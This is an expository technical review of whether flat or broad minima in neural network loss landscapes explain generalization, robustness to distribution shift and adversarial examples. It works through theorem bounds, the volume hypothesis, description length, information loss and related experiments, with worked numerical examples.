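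The formula also implies that some kinds of breadth are more useful than others, because only the curvature in the direction of the shift matters. For example, one of the made-up minima in the earlier table has eigenvalues of 10 and 10, and another has eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01. A shift of 0.1 in any direction adds 0.05 to the loss at the first minimum. At the second, it adds between 0.00005 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25 over random directions, even though the second minimum has about ten times the low-loss area. A large volume therefore gives little protection if the shift can point in a steep direction. For this argument, the trace and the largest eigenvalue are better measures than volume.

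Rescaling the weights does not change the extra loss, because the changes in curvature and shift offset each other. If the new data require ab = 1.1 instead of 1 in the earlier two-weight network a·ReLU(bx), raising b by 0.1 is enough from (1, 1), and raising it by 0.01 is enough from (10, 0.1). The curvature with respect to b is 1 at the first point and 100 at the second, so the extra loss is 0.005 at both. Low curvature is an advantage only if the shift isn't correspondingly larger, and nobody can measure the shift without data from the new domain.

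The assumption that the two surfaces have the same shape can also fail. Consider the one-weight network f(x) = wx with squared loss, ½(wx − y)², and the correct rule y = 2x. The best weight is 2 whatever the inputs are, so the minimum stays in the same place. But the curvature is the average of x², so it grows 100-fold when the inputs change from 1 to 10. If training stops at w = 2.1, the loss rises from 0.005 to 0.5. The curvature on the training data doesn't predict this increase.

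### Input changes as weight changes

The second argument starts from a single neuron, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. With weights w = (3, 1) and input x = (1, 2), the output is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. Adding (0.1, 0) to the input gives 3 × 1.1 + 1 × 2 = 5.3. Adding (0.06, 0.12) to the weights instead gives the same output, 3.06 × 1 + 1.12 × 2 = 5.3.

For any neuron and any nonzero input, the smallest weight change that matches an input change Δx is

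Δw = (w · Δx) x / ‖x‖²

In the example, w · Δx is 0.3 and ‖x‖² is 5, so the weight change is (0.06, 0.12). The same formula works for every neuron in the first layer of a network, so the later layers receive exactly the same numbers as they would from the changed input. The formula also implies that the relative weight change, ‖Δw‖/‖w‖, is at most the relative input change, ‖Δx‖/‖x‖. In the example, these are 4.2% and 4.5%.

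This is a reason to prefer measures of flatness that correct for the size of the weights. If the loss depends only on the product wx, its curvature with respect to w is x² times some number c, and its curvature with respect to x is w² times the same c. Therefore

w² × curvature in the weight = x² × curvature in the input

With w = 10, x = 1 and c = 1, the curvature is 1 in the weight but 100 in the input. This network looks flat by the ordinary measure, although small changes to its input have a large effect. The product on the left, which is relative flatness for a network with one weight, is 100.

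The equivalence is much weaker with more than one input. Suppose the neuron also processes (2, −1) and (1, 1). Adding the same change of (0.1, 0) to each of the three inputs raises the output by 0.3 each time. A weight change (a, b) with the same effect must satisfy a + 2b = 0.3, 2a − b = 0.3 and a + b = 0.3. The first and third equations give a = 0.3 and b = 0, but then 2a − b is 0.6, not 0.3, so no single weight change matches the input change on all three inputs.

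This example depends on the neuron having no bias, a constant that most neurons add to their output. If the neuron had a bias, raising it by 0.3 would solve the problem. In general, a single change to a fully connected first layer can match a shift that applies the same simple operation to every input, as the table shows.

| Change to the inputs | Matching change to the first layer |
|---|---|
| Add the same vector c to every input, such as extra brightness | Add w · c to each neuron's bias |
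| Multiply every input by 0.9 | Multiply the weights by 0.9 |
| Apply the same blur or rotation, a matrix R, to every input | Replace the weight matrix W with WR |
| Add different noise to every input | None in general |

If every input gets different noise, a weight change that matches the noise must satisfy a separate equation for each training example. A neuron connected to every number in a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 weights and a bias, but there are 50,000 training images, so generally no weight change satisfies every equation. Even when a matching weight change exists, it can be too large for flatness to help. For example, rotating every image by 60 degrees is equivalent to one specific, large change of W.

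Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, begin with the same observation about linear models and extend it to deep networks. When an input changes, they write the new features entering the last layer as φ(x) + sAφ(x), where s is the size of the change in the features relative to the length of φ(x), and A is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. By the identity behind relative flatness, this has the same effect on the layer's output as changing its weights from w to w + swA. If the features change by at most C times as much as the input does, and every feature vector has length at least r, then s is at most C/r times the size of the input change.

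However, the rotation A depends on the input. To turn (1, 2) into the direction of the change (0.1, 0), A has to rotate it clockwise by 63 degrees, while (2, −1) needs a counterclockwise rotation of 27 degrees. Ordinary flatness measurements apply one weight change to all the training examples and record the average loss, so they don't directly limit how much the loss can rise when each example gets a different weight change.

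### Theorems about new distributions

Cha and colleagues prove two upper bounds on the loss in a new domain. They assume that the loss is between 0 and 1, that the weights lie in a region of limited diameter, and that one labelling rule applies in all domains. The first theorem holds for all weights at once, with probability at least 1 − p over the choice of training examples:

loss on the new domain < highest training loss within a distance γ of the weights + ½ × average divergence + confidence term

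The highest nearby training loss is the training loss plus worst-case sharpness, so it is lower for flat minima. The divergence between two domains is twice the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Half the divergence is therefore 0 for identical domains and 1 for domains that never overlap. The confidence term covers the possibility that the training sample is unrepresentative:

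confidence term = maximum over k of √((vₖ ln(m/vₖ) + ln(N/p)) / m)

Here m is the number of training examples, and N is the number of small regions that the proof uses to cover the weight space. N equals (D/γ)^d, rounded up, for a space of diameter D with d weights. The VC dimension vₖ is the largest number of examples that the networks in region k can label in every possible way.

The second theorem concerns the weights whose highest nearby training loss is as low as possible. It bounds how much worse they do on the new domain than the best weights for that domain. The bound is their highest nearby training loss minus the lowest ordinary training loss, plus the full average divergence and two confidence terms. Cha and colleagues conclude that searching for flat minima reduces the gap between domains.

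The first step of the proof shows that moving to the new domain raises the expected loss by at most half the divergence, whether the network is flat or sharp. Flatness matters only in the second step, which uses the training sample to bound the expected loss on the training domains. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a flat network loses less accuracy than a sharp one when the domain changes.

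The divergence is also very large for most shifts that interest researchers. If some rule could always tell the photographs from the sketches, the event "this is a sketch" would have probability 0 in one domain and 1 in the other. Half the divergence would then be 1, the highest possible loss. If the correct labels differ between domains, the bound also needs a term for the disagreement. Cha and colleagues point out that this term is easy to add, but flatness doesn't shrink it either.

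The confidence term makes the bound uninformative even if the domains are identical. The following calculation is not in the paper. With the 23 million weights of ResNet-50, the network that Cha and colleagues used, a diameter 10 times the radius γ, and 10,000 training images (about as many as in PACS), ln N is about 53 million. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a confidence term of about 73, but the loss cannot exceed 1. The VC part of the formula can only increase this number. The proof in the paper's appendix divides by 2m instead of m, which lowers the result to about 51.

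To bring the term down to 1 with the main formula, we would need more than 53 million images or a radius γ of at least 99.95% of the diameter. At that radius, the highest nearby loss would be the maximum over almost every network in the weight space, including very bad ones. Cha and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence term grows without limit as γ approaches zero. They attribute this to a loose step in the proof, the union bound over all the regions. They note the same problem in the original analysis of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains on the highest loss near the current weights. A loose bound could still rank networks correctly, but only experiments can show whether it does.

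Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, try to give flatness a role in the shift itself. They divide the space of possible examples into K cells. A network is robust to the degree ε if its loss on any example differs by at most ε from its loss on a training example in the same cell. For a loss of at most M and samples of n examples from each domain, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − p,

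loss on the new domain ≤ training loss + M × distance + 2ε + 3M√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/p)) / n)

The distance adds up, over all cells, the difference between each cell's share of the training examples and its share of the new examples. If the shift only moves examples within their cells, this distance is zero, but the divergence in the bound from Cha and colleagues could still be at its maximum.

A second theorem limits ε using sharpness, but only for networks with one hidden ReLU layer. The first-layer weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights. The loss must be convex in the network's output, and its second derivatives with respect to the example must change at a limited rate within each cell. Zou and colleagues also assume that each cell's highest-loss training example lies within some distance r of a point where the loss is lowest. With a probability that depends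 on the random first layer, ε is then at most

½r² × ([n′ + O(d/h)] κ + (4/3)Cr)

where κ is the squared length of the output weights times the trace of the Hessian, n′ is at most n, d is the number of inputs, h is the number of hidden neurons, and C is the limit on how fast the second derivatives change. The product κ is the many-weight version of the one in the single-neuron example. Of the three sets of bounds, this gives flatness its clearest role in handling a shift, since a smaller κ directly limits how much the loss can vary among similar inputs.

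The size of the cells is the weak point, because large cells increase r and therefore ε, while small cells increase K. With 10,000 examples, M = 1 and p = 0.05, the last term of the first theorem reaches 1 at about 800 cells. Dividing the range of each of just ten pixels in half produces 1,024 cells, so for images the cells have to be very coarse. The number of weights doesn't appear in this term, which is an advantage over the bound from Cha and colleagues. But the restriction to a random first layer excludes the networks that people use for image classification, because those learn their own features.

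*Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Schapiro and Zhao, 2024) measures the shift with the Wasserstein distance. In its simplest form, this is the smallest average distance that examples must move to turn one distribution into the other. It suits small changes better than the divergence does. Adding 0.01 to one pixel of every image can produce a divergence of 2 if the old and new values never coincide, but the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.01.

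They assume that the loss is between 0 and 1 and is Lipschitz in the label, the input and the weights, which means that it changes by at most a constant times the change in each. For a model θ₁ on one distribution and a model θ₂ on another, they prove

|highest expected loss near θ₁ − expected loss of θ₂| ≤ sharpness of θ₁ + O(‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + Wasserstein distance)

Combining this with an in-distribution bound from the original SAM paper gives a bound on the error of θ₁. This bound also requires that adding random noise to the weights of θ₁ doesn't lower its expected loss, which should be true at a minimum of the loss.

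When a single model is evaluated on both distributions, the two sets of weights are identical, so the distance between them is zero. The Lipschitz assumption alone then limits the change in loss to a constant times the Wasserstein distance. Sharpness appears in the theorem because the left side uses the highest loss near θ₁ instead of the loss at θ₁. As in the first bound, flatness doesn't reduce the term for the distance between the distributions.

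Schapiro and Zhao also study gradual domain adaptation, in which a model passes through a series of unlabelled intermediate domains and retrains on its own predicted labels in each one. They acknowledge that their bound for this setting is asymptotically no better than an earlier one by Wang and colleagues, which does not use sharpness. Their bound is also looser for finite samples because it adds terms for sharpness, the size of the weights and the change in weights between domains. Since SAM still improved accuracy in their experiments, they see this as further evidence of a gap between SAM's theory and its practical results. They suggest that a better analysis would study the particular solutions SAM finds instead of covering every possible model.

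### Features missing from the training data

The main objection to both arguments is that a loss surface can be flat simply because some weights don't affect the model's outputs on the training data. For example, in the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, if x₂ is zero in every training example, the training loss doesn't depend on w₂ and is perfectly flat in that direction. Plain gradient descent leaves w₂ at its starting value, because the gradient with respect to w₂ is always zero.

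Suppose the correct rule is y = x₁ and training finds w₁ = 1. A model with w₂ = 0 and a model with w₂ = 50 have the same training loss and the same Hessian. On a new input of (1, 1), the first gives the correct answer, 1, and the second gives 51. The shifted-surface argument fails because the new data create a steep valley in w₂ where the old surface was flat. The weight-change argument fails because the new value of x₂ raises the second model's output by 50, which is equivalent to raising w₁ by 50.

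The theorems still hold in this case, but their bounds are uninformative. The event "x₂ is not zero" has probability 0 in training and can have probability 1 in the new domain, so half the divergence is 1. In the bound from Zou and colleagues, the new examples can all fall into cells with no training examples, which gives the maximum distance of 2. The Wasserstein distance may be modest, but the Lipschitz constant must be large enough to cover models with w₂ = 50.

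A similar problem could occur in an image classifier trained only on grey pictures, each given to it as separate red, green and blue values. The three values are equal at every pixel, so the training loss doesn't depend on how the first layer responds to differences between them. Colour photographs contain such differences, and the classifier's response to them depends on its starting weights.

Relative flatness works somewhat better than ordinary curvature in the two-input example because it multiplies the curvature by the squared length of the weight vector. If x₁ is 1 in every training example, relative flatness is 1 for the model with w₂ = 0 and 2,501 for the one with w₂ = 50. It therefore favours small weights on unseen features, as does weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. This helps if x₂ is irrelevant, but the training data provide no evidence about whether it is. If the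 correct rule is y = x₁ + 50x₂, the model with w₂ = 50 is right and the flatter one is wrong.

Misleading cues cause a related failure. Let x₁ be the shape of a cow and x₂ be grass, and suppose every training picture of a cow has both features equal to 1 and a correct output of 1. The loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², so the weights (1, 0), which use the shape, and (0, 1), which use the grass, both fit perfectly. They have the same Hessian, adaptive sharpness and relative flatness. A cow on a beach gives the input (1, 0), for which the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Splitting the weight evenly as (½, ½) halves the relative flatness measure, where lower values mean flatter, so this model counts as flatter than both, but it outputs only 0.5 for the cow on the beach. Any preference for the correct cue has to come from something other than flatness, such as more varied data or the design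 of the network.

### Robustness to small adversarial changes

Flatness is more likely to help when the inputs barely change. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier fail. Walter and colleagues concluded that flatness protects against adversarial examples only in a small neighbourhood of the original input.

For one example, they calculate that the sharpness of a classifier's last layer is

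κ = ‖w‖² × (sum over classes of q(1 − q)) × ‖φ(x)‖²

where q is the probability the network gives to each class. This is a simplified, upper-bound version of relative flatness, and larger values again mean a sharper minimum. They show that in ReLU networks made from standard layers, the curvature in earlier layers derives from the curvature in the last, though this doesn't hold for transformers. They then prove that changing an input by a distance t raises the loss by at most a multiple of κt² plus a multiple of t³. The second part doesn't depend on κ, so even a perfectly flat network gets only a limited guarantee. With 10 classes, 512 features, feature vectors of length at least 1, features that change no faster than the input, and a tolerated rise in loss of 0.1, the guarantee for κ = 0 reaches only to t ≈ 0.078, where no input is longer than 1. (The example is not from the paper.)

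One study tested the link between flatness and robustness with four kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It varied sharpness without retraining by multiplying the last layer's weights by factors between 0.25 and 50, with larger factors giving flatter networks. When the images were then attacked in 25 very small steps, the loss of the flatter networks hardly rose at first. In an example with a factor of 50, the loss stayed almost constant for most of the attack and then suddenly jumped. Images with lower sharpness before the attack also had wider regions of nearly constant loss around them.

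This experiment is only about the loss. Scaling up the logits doesn't change the predicted labels, so the flattened networks misclassify exactly the same altered images as the original. Walter and colleagues accept that the safe regions are too small to prevent wrong labels.

As a stronger attack progressed, sharpness rose to a peak at the boundary between two classes, then fell almost to zero while the loss remained high. Walter and colleagues call this flat region of confident mistakes the "Uncanny Valley". This follows from the formula for κ. With two classes, the sum of q(1 − q) is 0.02 when the correct class has probability 0.99, 0.5 when it has probability 0.5, and 0.02 again when it has probability 0.01. If the features keep the same length, a confident wrong answer is therefore as flat as a confident right one. Low sharpness at a new input is thus no evidence that the network has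 classified it correctly.

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, criticizes the guarantee, arguing that Walter and colleagues left out the slope of the loss on individual examples. At a minimum of the training loss, the average slope is zero, but the slopes for individual examples may only cancel out. These individual slopes matter because, as seen with the rotation A, different input changes correspond to different weight changes for each example.

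Opazo's counterexample uses a training set of three examples, all with an input of 1. Two belong to class 1 and one belongs to class 0, so the best model gives class 1 a probability of ⅔. Lowering the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a class-1 example by 0.00232. Under the published formula, the rise should be at most 0.000011, but the actual rise is more than 210 times that limit. If the tolerated rise is 0.0001, the formula implies that input changes of up to 0.0299 are safe, yet a change of 0.01 already raises the loss by about 23 times the tolerance.

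If all three inputs fall to 0.99, the loss on the class-0 example falls by nearly as much as the other two losses rise combined, so the average loss rises by only about 0.000005. If the class-1 inputs fall to 0.99 while the class-0 input rises to 1.01, the average loss rises by about 0.0031, roughly 600 times as much. Flatness is a good guide to the effect of shifts that move all the inputs alike, but a poor guide when the shift differs between classes.

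The slopes would matter less if a network fitted every example almost perfectly. Opazo therefore measured the slopes in five trained CIFAR-10 networks on 2,048 test images, changing the last layer's features in the direction that raised the loss fastest. When the change was 0.1% of the feature vector's length, the omitted slope term was typically 10.6 times as large as the curvature term. For changes of up to 0.3%, the actual rise in loss exceeded the curvature term for every image in every network.

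κ also has a problem similar to the rescaling problem. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class raises all the logits equally and leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, but it can make κ as large as we like. In the counterexample, the two class weights are 0 and 0.693, and κ is 0.21. Adding 10 to both weights raises κ to about 95. Subtracting the average weight vector from every class's weights removes this ambiguity. The ambiguity also matters when κ is used as a training penalty. Opazo took 45 pairs of models and trained each model for one step with the penalty. The models in each pair started with matching predictions, but one had a κ 100 times the other's. After the step, the two models in every pair made different predictions.

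Opazo's corrected guarantee keeps the slope. If the features change by a distance t, the loss rises by at most

t‖g‖ + (B²/8)t²

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features and B is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. For the counterexample it allows a rise of 0.00232, almost exactly the true value, and the safe distance for a tolerance of 0.0001 shrinks from 0.0299 to about 0.0004. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the bound was accurate for tiny changes but was typically 38 times too high when the features changed by 1% of their length. It also covers only changes in the features. A guarantee about the inputs needs a separate limit on how fast the earlier layers can change those features.

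## Are broad basins simpler solutions, and does training prefer them?

Another argument for broad basins is that they hold simpler solutions, which are more likely to predict new data correctly. Broad basins also fill more of weight space, which may be why training tends to end in them. Experiments partly support both ideas, with clear exceptions. Simplicity is not always an advantage when the inputs change, because the simplest solution may rely on a misleading cue.

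### Description length

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber favored flat minima because their weights can be specified with fewer digits. For example, suppose a model has one weight w between −1 and 1, its loss is L = ½λw², and a loss of up to 0.01 is acceptable. The acceptable interval is 0.28 wide for λ = 1 and 0.028 wide for λ = 100, so specifying w closely enough takes log₂(2/0.28), or about 2.8 bits, in the first case and 6.1 bits in the second. If one basin is 10% wider than another in each of 269,722 directions, its weights take about 37,000 fewer bits to specify.

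Rescaling affects the number of bits needed to specify the weights less than it affects sharpness. In the two-weight network a·ReLU(bx), moving (a, b) from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) makes the acceptable range of b ten times narrower and that of a ten times wider. Specifying b then takes 3.3 more bits and specifying a takes 3.3 fewer, so the total stays the same.

Short descriptions are useful because there are few of them. A function that is wrong on 5% of inputs has a probability of 0.95^10,000, or about 2^−740, of getting 10,000 random training examples right. If we fix a code before seeing the data, fewer than 2^501 functions have descriptions of 500 bits or less. The probability that any of these functions with a 5% error rate fits all the examples is therefore below 2^−239. For descriptions of up to 1,000 bits, the same calculation gives no guarantee. It also assumes that new inputs come from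 the same source as the training examples, so it gives no reason to trust a short description on inputs from elsewhere.

### The volume hypothesis

Volume and description length express the same quantity. A region that fills a fraction p of weight space takes log₂(1/p) bits to specify, and random guesses need 1/p attempts on average to hit it. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) explains how this makes guessing a real learning method. Guess and Check draws random weights until they fit the training data. If simple functions fill more of the space, random guesses find them sooner. An early success means the method tried few alternatives, so the counting argument above applies.

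Chiang and colleagues proposed that ordinary training succeeds for much the same reason. According to their volume hypothesis, among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill far more of the space than those that don't. Almost any procedure that lowers the training loss should then find weights that generalize well, without relying on any special property of gradient descent.

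In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose describe a strong version of the hypothesis, in which training samples weights exactly as Bayesian inference would. They think this version is probably false for real networks. In a quadratic valley, for example, gradient descent moves the weights to the bottom much faster along steep directions than along shallow ones, so the final weights are not spread as Bayesian inference requires. They find a weaker version more plausible, in which training matches Bayesian inference between basins, so the chance of ending in a low-loss region depends on how much of the initialization distribution its neighbourhood covers.

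Any of these versions of the volume hypothesis could be true even if training usually ended in a narrow basin, because a million narrow basins can have more total volume than one broad basin.

### Random networks compared with trained ones

Guess and Check tests this directly, but only on tiny training sets, because the number of guesses grows exponentially with the number of examples. Chiang and colleagues found that random networks did about as well as trained ones at similar values of a normalized loss. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to a poor choice of starting weights.

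They collected 2,000 small convolutional networks that correctly classified 16 handwritten zeros and sevens. Random networks averaged 82.8% on test images. SGD reached 83.6% when it started from weights between −1 and 1, as in the earlier work. Such large weights produce large logits, so the loss and its gradient become tiny as soon as the labels are right, and training practically stops. With a standard initialization, SGD reached 96.3%. Making the networks wider also improved SGD but had little effect on the random networks. On this task, SGD finds solutions that are better than typical ones and fill only a small part of the space.

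In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used much more training data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used methods from molecular physics to estimate how much of weight space corresponds to each level of test performance. On four tasks, they found that the most common kind of low-loss network generally did better than networks trained with SGD. The advantage was larger in narrower networks.

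Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement, and tested training sets of intermediate size. They used networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so volume here means the number of weight settings. A random walk flipped a few weights at a time and avoided combinations of training and test accuracy that it had already visited often. They worked out how many networks have each combination from the corrections needed to make the walk visit all combinations equally. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for their base network, which has 75,958 weights. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among networks that fit every training image. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

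| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

The gap shrinks from about 30 percentage points to 13.5 on MNIST, and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST. Most of the other networks show the same trend. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the design of the network matters more as data accumulate. The trend is less clear if we compare the ratio of errors instead. On MNIST, the typical random network makes 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. So part of the shrinking gap on MNIST may arise because both methods are approaching 100% accuracy.

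In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorization, a standard simplified model of a neural network. They proved that Guess and Check generalizes worse as the model gets wider, and they believe this is the first proof that it can do worse than gradient descent. Volume therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for wide models.

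### Volumes of the basins that training finds

Another kind of test compares the basins that training finds with ones it could have found but didn't. Huang and colleagues created the second kind by "poisoning", which means training networks to fit the ordinary training examples and also to give wrong answers on extra ones. These networks still fit the ordinary data but did badly on test data, and their basins were much smaller. Fan and colleagues found the same on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where adding even about 3% mislabelled examples noticeably reduced basin volume.

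They then tested the effect of extra examples with correct labels by training networks on different amounts of data. They measured every network's basin using the training loss on the same small set, moving the weights in 500 random directions, scaled to the size of the weights, until the loss passed a threshold. On 60 MNIST images, the networks trained on only those images had larger basins than the networks trained on all 60,000. But a fully connected network trained on the 60 images reached only 67.5% test accuracy, compared with 97.7% for one trained on the full set. Training on the small set therefore found flatter solutions and missed sharper ones that were much more accurate on test data.

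When Fan and colleagues added images, the basins of networks that had not trained on them quickly shrank to nothing, because those networks got some of the new images wrong. The networks trained on the larger set then had the largest basins. In the image tasks, the largest distance the weights could move followed a power law in the number of examples. For the fully connected MNIST network, 1,000 times as much data reduced that distance by a factor of about 3.6.

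These results support the idea that training prefers large basins, but not that the flattest solution is best. The evidence for this preference is less clear in modular arithmetic and in separating points on a spiral, where training sometimes found smaller basins than it did with larger training sets. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be so many small basins that training is more likely to end in one of them than in a large one, though they did not count the small basins.

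Their arithmetic experiment also suggests that a simpler solution can have a narrower basin. Neural networks trained on modular addition can fit the training examples early but start getting the test examples right only much later, which researchers call grokking. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs, the training loss hardly changed and test accuracy rose sharply, yet the basin shrank. Other researchers have found that networks become more compressible during grokking, which suggests that the later solution is simpler. Its basin may be narrower because it needs precise weights.

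Scherlis and Belrose made estimates for two somewhat larger networks, an image classifier with 3.4 million weights and the language model Pythia 31M. They counted nearby weights as part of a network's region only if the predictions stayed almost the same. They estimated that weights drawn from Pythia's initialization distribution would fall in its region with a probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000. That corresponds to a description of about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 39 for each of the model's roughly 31 million weights, which is more than storing every weight as an ordinary 32-bit number would take. Either the probability estimate is far too low, or the initialization distribution is a poor code for trained weights.

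Sampling random directions is likely to underestimate the volume because a high-dimensional region can extend much further along a few directions than along most others, and random directions nearly always miss those few. Scherlis and Belrose reduced the problem by sampling flatter directions more often, but they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. Comparisons between networks are more informative than the absolute values. The poisoned image classifier ended with a smaller volume than the unpoisoned one, but it had the larger volume for much of training. The order changed only after about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network started to overfit.

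### Information loss as a cause of breadth

To explain why some solutions are broader than others, Hebbar (2022) proposed in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* that broad solutions come from networks that discard information about their inputs.

Hebbar begins by counting constraints in a network with N weights, one output and k training examples, where N is larger than k. Keeping the output on the first example fixed stops the weights from moving in one direction, the gradient of that output with respect to the weights, and leaves the other N − 1 directions free. Each further example removes at most one more direction, so at least N − k remain free. Hebbar calls the surface they form a behavior manifold. If the gradients for different examples are linearly dependent, meaning that some are combinations of the others, the examples remove fewer than k directions and more remain free.

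A made-up network with four weights shows how this can happen:

f(x) = c·ReLU(ax₁ + bx₂) + d

Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the correct output is 1 for both. The table gives two solutions that fit perfectly.

| Weights (a, b, c, d) | Output gradient on (1, 0) | Output gradient on (0, 1) | Free directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 |
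| (−1, −1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 3 |

In both solutions, the ReLU outputs the same value for the two inputs, so the gradients with respect to the later weights c and d are identical for both inputs. With weights (1, 1, 1, 0), the gradients with respect to a and b still differ. With weights (−1, −1, 1, 1), the ReLU is off for both inputs, so the gradients with respect to a and b are zero. The full gradients are then identical, and the two examples together remove only one direction.

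If a network has identical activations for all k inputs at some layer, the gradients for those inputs can differ only in their components for the weights before that layer. If there are fewer than k − 1 such weights, the gradients must be linearly dependent. Hebbar therefore expected the effect to be stronger when networks discard information early. He also assumed that, other things being equal, training reaches a solution surface with more dimensions from a larger region of starting weights.

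All the weights on a behavior manifold give the same outputs on the training inputs, but they may give different outputs on other inputs. In the example with weights (−1, −1, 1, 1), c has no effect on the training outputs. On the new input (−1, 0), however, the ReLU turns on and the output is c + 1.

### Criticisms of the argument

A commenter objected that the geometry is standard. The dimension count follows from the submersion theorem, which holds for smooth functions in general, so it would be surprising if the count alone revealed anything specific to neural networks. Hebbar replied that the mathematics was only groundwork for his real claim, which was about how networks lose information.

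The same commenter questioned the step from gradients to curvature. If J is the matrix whose rows are the output gradients and A contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, then

Hessian of the loss = JᵀAJ + (slope of the loss in the outputs) × (second derivatives of the network)

With squared error and a perfect fit, A is a constant times the identity matrix and the second term is zero. The number of nonzero eigenvalues then equals the number of linearly independent gradients. In other cases this can fail, because at a minimum in the weights the loss can still have a nonzero derivative with respect to some outputs. Hebbar, who had assumed squared error, replied that at a perfect fit the equality also holds for other losses that treat each output separately, and for cross-entropy if we count the predicted probabilities, not the logits, as outputs. But a classifier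 usually approaches zero loss only as its weights grow without limit, and he had largely ignored that case.

Another objection was that linearly dependent gradients need not mean lost information. For example, in the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 2) have the dependent gradients (1, 1) and (2, 2), so the weights can move along one direction without changing either output. The model still distinguishes the inputs unless its output is zero, because it gives the second twice the output of the first. The second example is redundant, but the network has discarded no information. Hebbar said that dependent gradients suggest information loss but do not prove it.

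Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, argued that the steepness of the remaining directions also matters. If the size of the weights is limited, even a free direction has a finite length, so a direction that is almost free may contribute nearly as much volume. Hebbar agreed that he had left out the widths of the remaining directions, and thought it was even more important that he had left out the number of separate solution surfaces. He later wrote that he no longer thought the precise claim was relevant to practical networks, though an approximate version might be.

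*Information Loss --> Basin flatness* reports that, contrary to the simplest prediction, the number of free directions was not a good predictor of which solution training found in networks with about 20 weights and four training examples. As the networks got larger, training found the extra-flat solutions less often, but the networks' behavior on new inputs became more consistent from run to run.

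Other participants in the same research training program tested this in 2022 with XOR, which equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and has only four training examples. They trained small networks 150 times from different random weights and counted the near-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian at the end of each run. They expected most runs to reach the maximum count, because minima with the most near-zero eigenvalues should attract the most starting points. Instead, the counts formed a roughly symmetrical distribution that peaked slightly below the maximum, and wider networks reached the maximum less often.

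One explanation is that slightly less flat minima are much more common, so more training runs end in one of them. Another, from a comment on the experiment, is that the slopes around a minimum matter as well as how flat it is at the bottom. A ball rolls more easily into a wide funnel with a tiny bottom than into a narrow shaft with a flat one. The experiment measured only the flatness at the bottom, not the basin of attraction.

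### Curvature or something better?

*Why I stopped being into basin broadness* argues that the Hessian is a summary of J, and that studying J directly would be more useful. In the formula above, J describes how each output responds to each weight, while A depends only on the loss function and on how far the outputs are from the targets. The product JJᵀ, known as the neural tangent kernel, is already a standard tool for predicting how networks generalize.

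At weights (1, 1, 1, 0), the four-weight network's Hessian for squared error has eigenvalues 5, 1, 0 and 0. We can't tell from these eigenvalues how learning about one input affects the output on another, but we can calculate it from the output gradients. The gradient is (1, 0, 1, 1) for the training input (1, 0) and (1, 1, 2, 1) for the new input (1, 1). Their dot product is 4, and the first gradient's dot product with itself is 3, so a small training step that raises the output on (1, 0) by 0.03 raises the output on (1, 1) by about 0.04. This calculation can be repeated for each new input, whereas the Hessian of the training loss includes only the training inputs.

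A commenter replied that singular learning theory rescues much of the intuition about broad basins, provided that the learning coefficient r replaces second derivatives as the measure of breadth. With n training examples, a Bayesian learner prefers the region with the lowest value of approximately

n × training loss + r × ln n

If one region has a loss of 0.10 and r = 10, and another has a loss of 0.05 and r = 50, their totals with 1,000 examples are 169 and 395, so the learner prefers the first region, which is broader. With 100,000 examples the totals are 10,115 and 5,576, so it prefers the second, which is narrower but fits better. This resembles Fan and colleagues' finding that more data moved training towards solutions that had been relatively sharp.

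The reply answers the objection to curvature, but J is still appealing for predicting what happens on a particular new input. The theory is also about Bayesian learners. The commenter acknowledged that ordinary training isn't Bayesian, but argued that the Bayesian quantities are still relevant to it.

### When the simplest solution uses the wrong cue

Pakman and colleagues point out that how well a network generalizes depends on the test data as well as on its weights and training set. Networks in a region that fills most of the low-loss volume may do well on new photographs and badly on sketches, so tests of the volume hypothesis on ordinary test sets cannot show what happens out of distribution.

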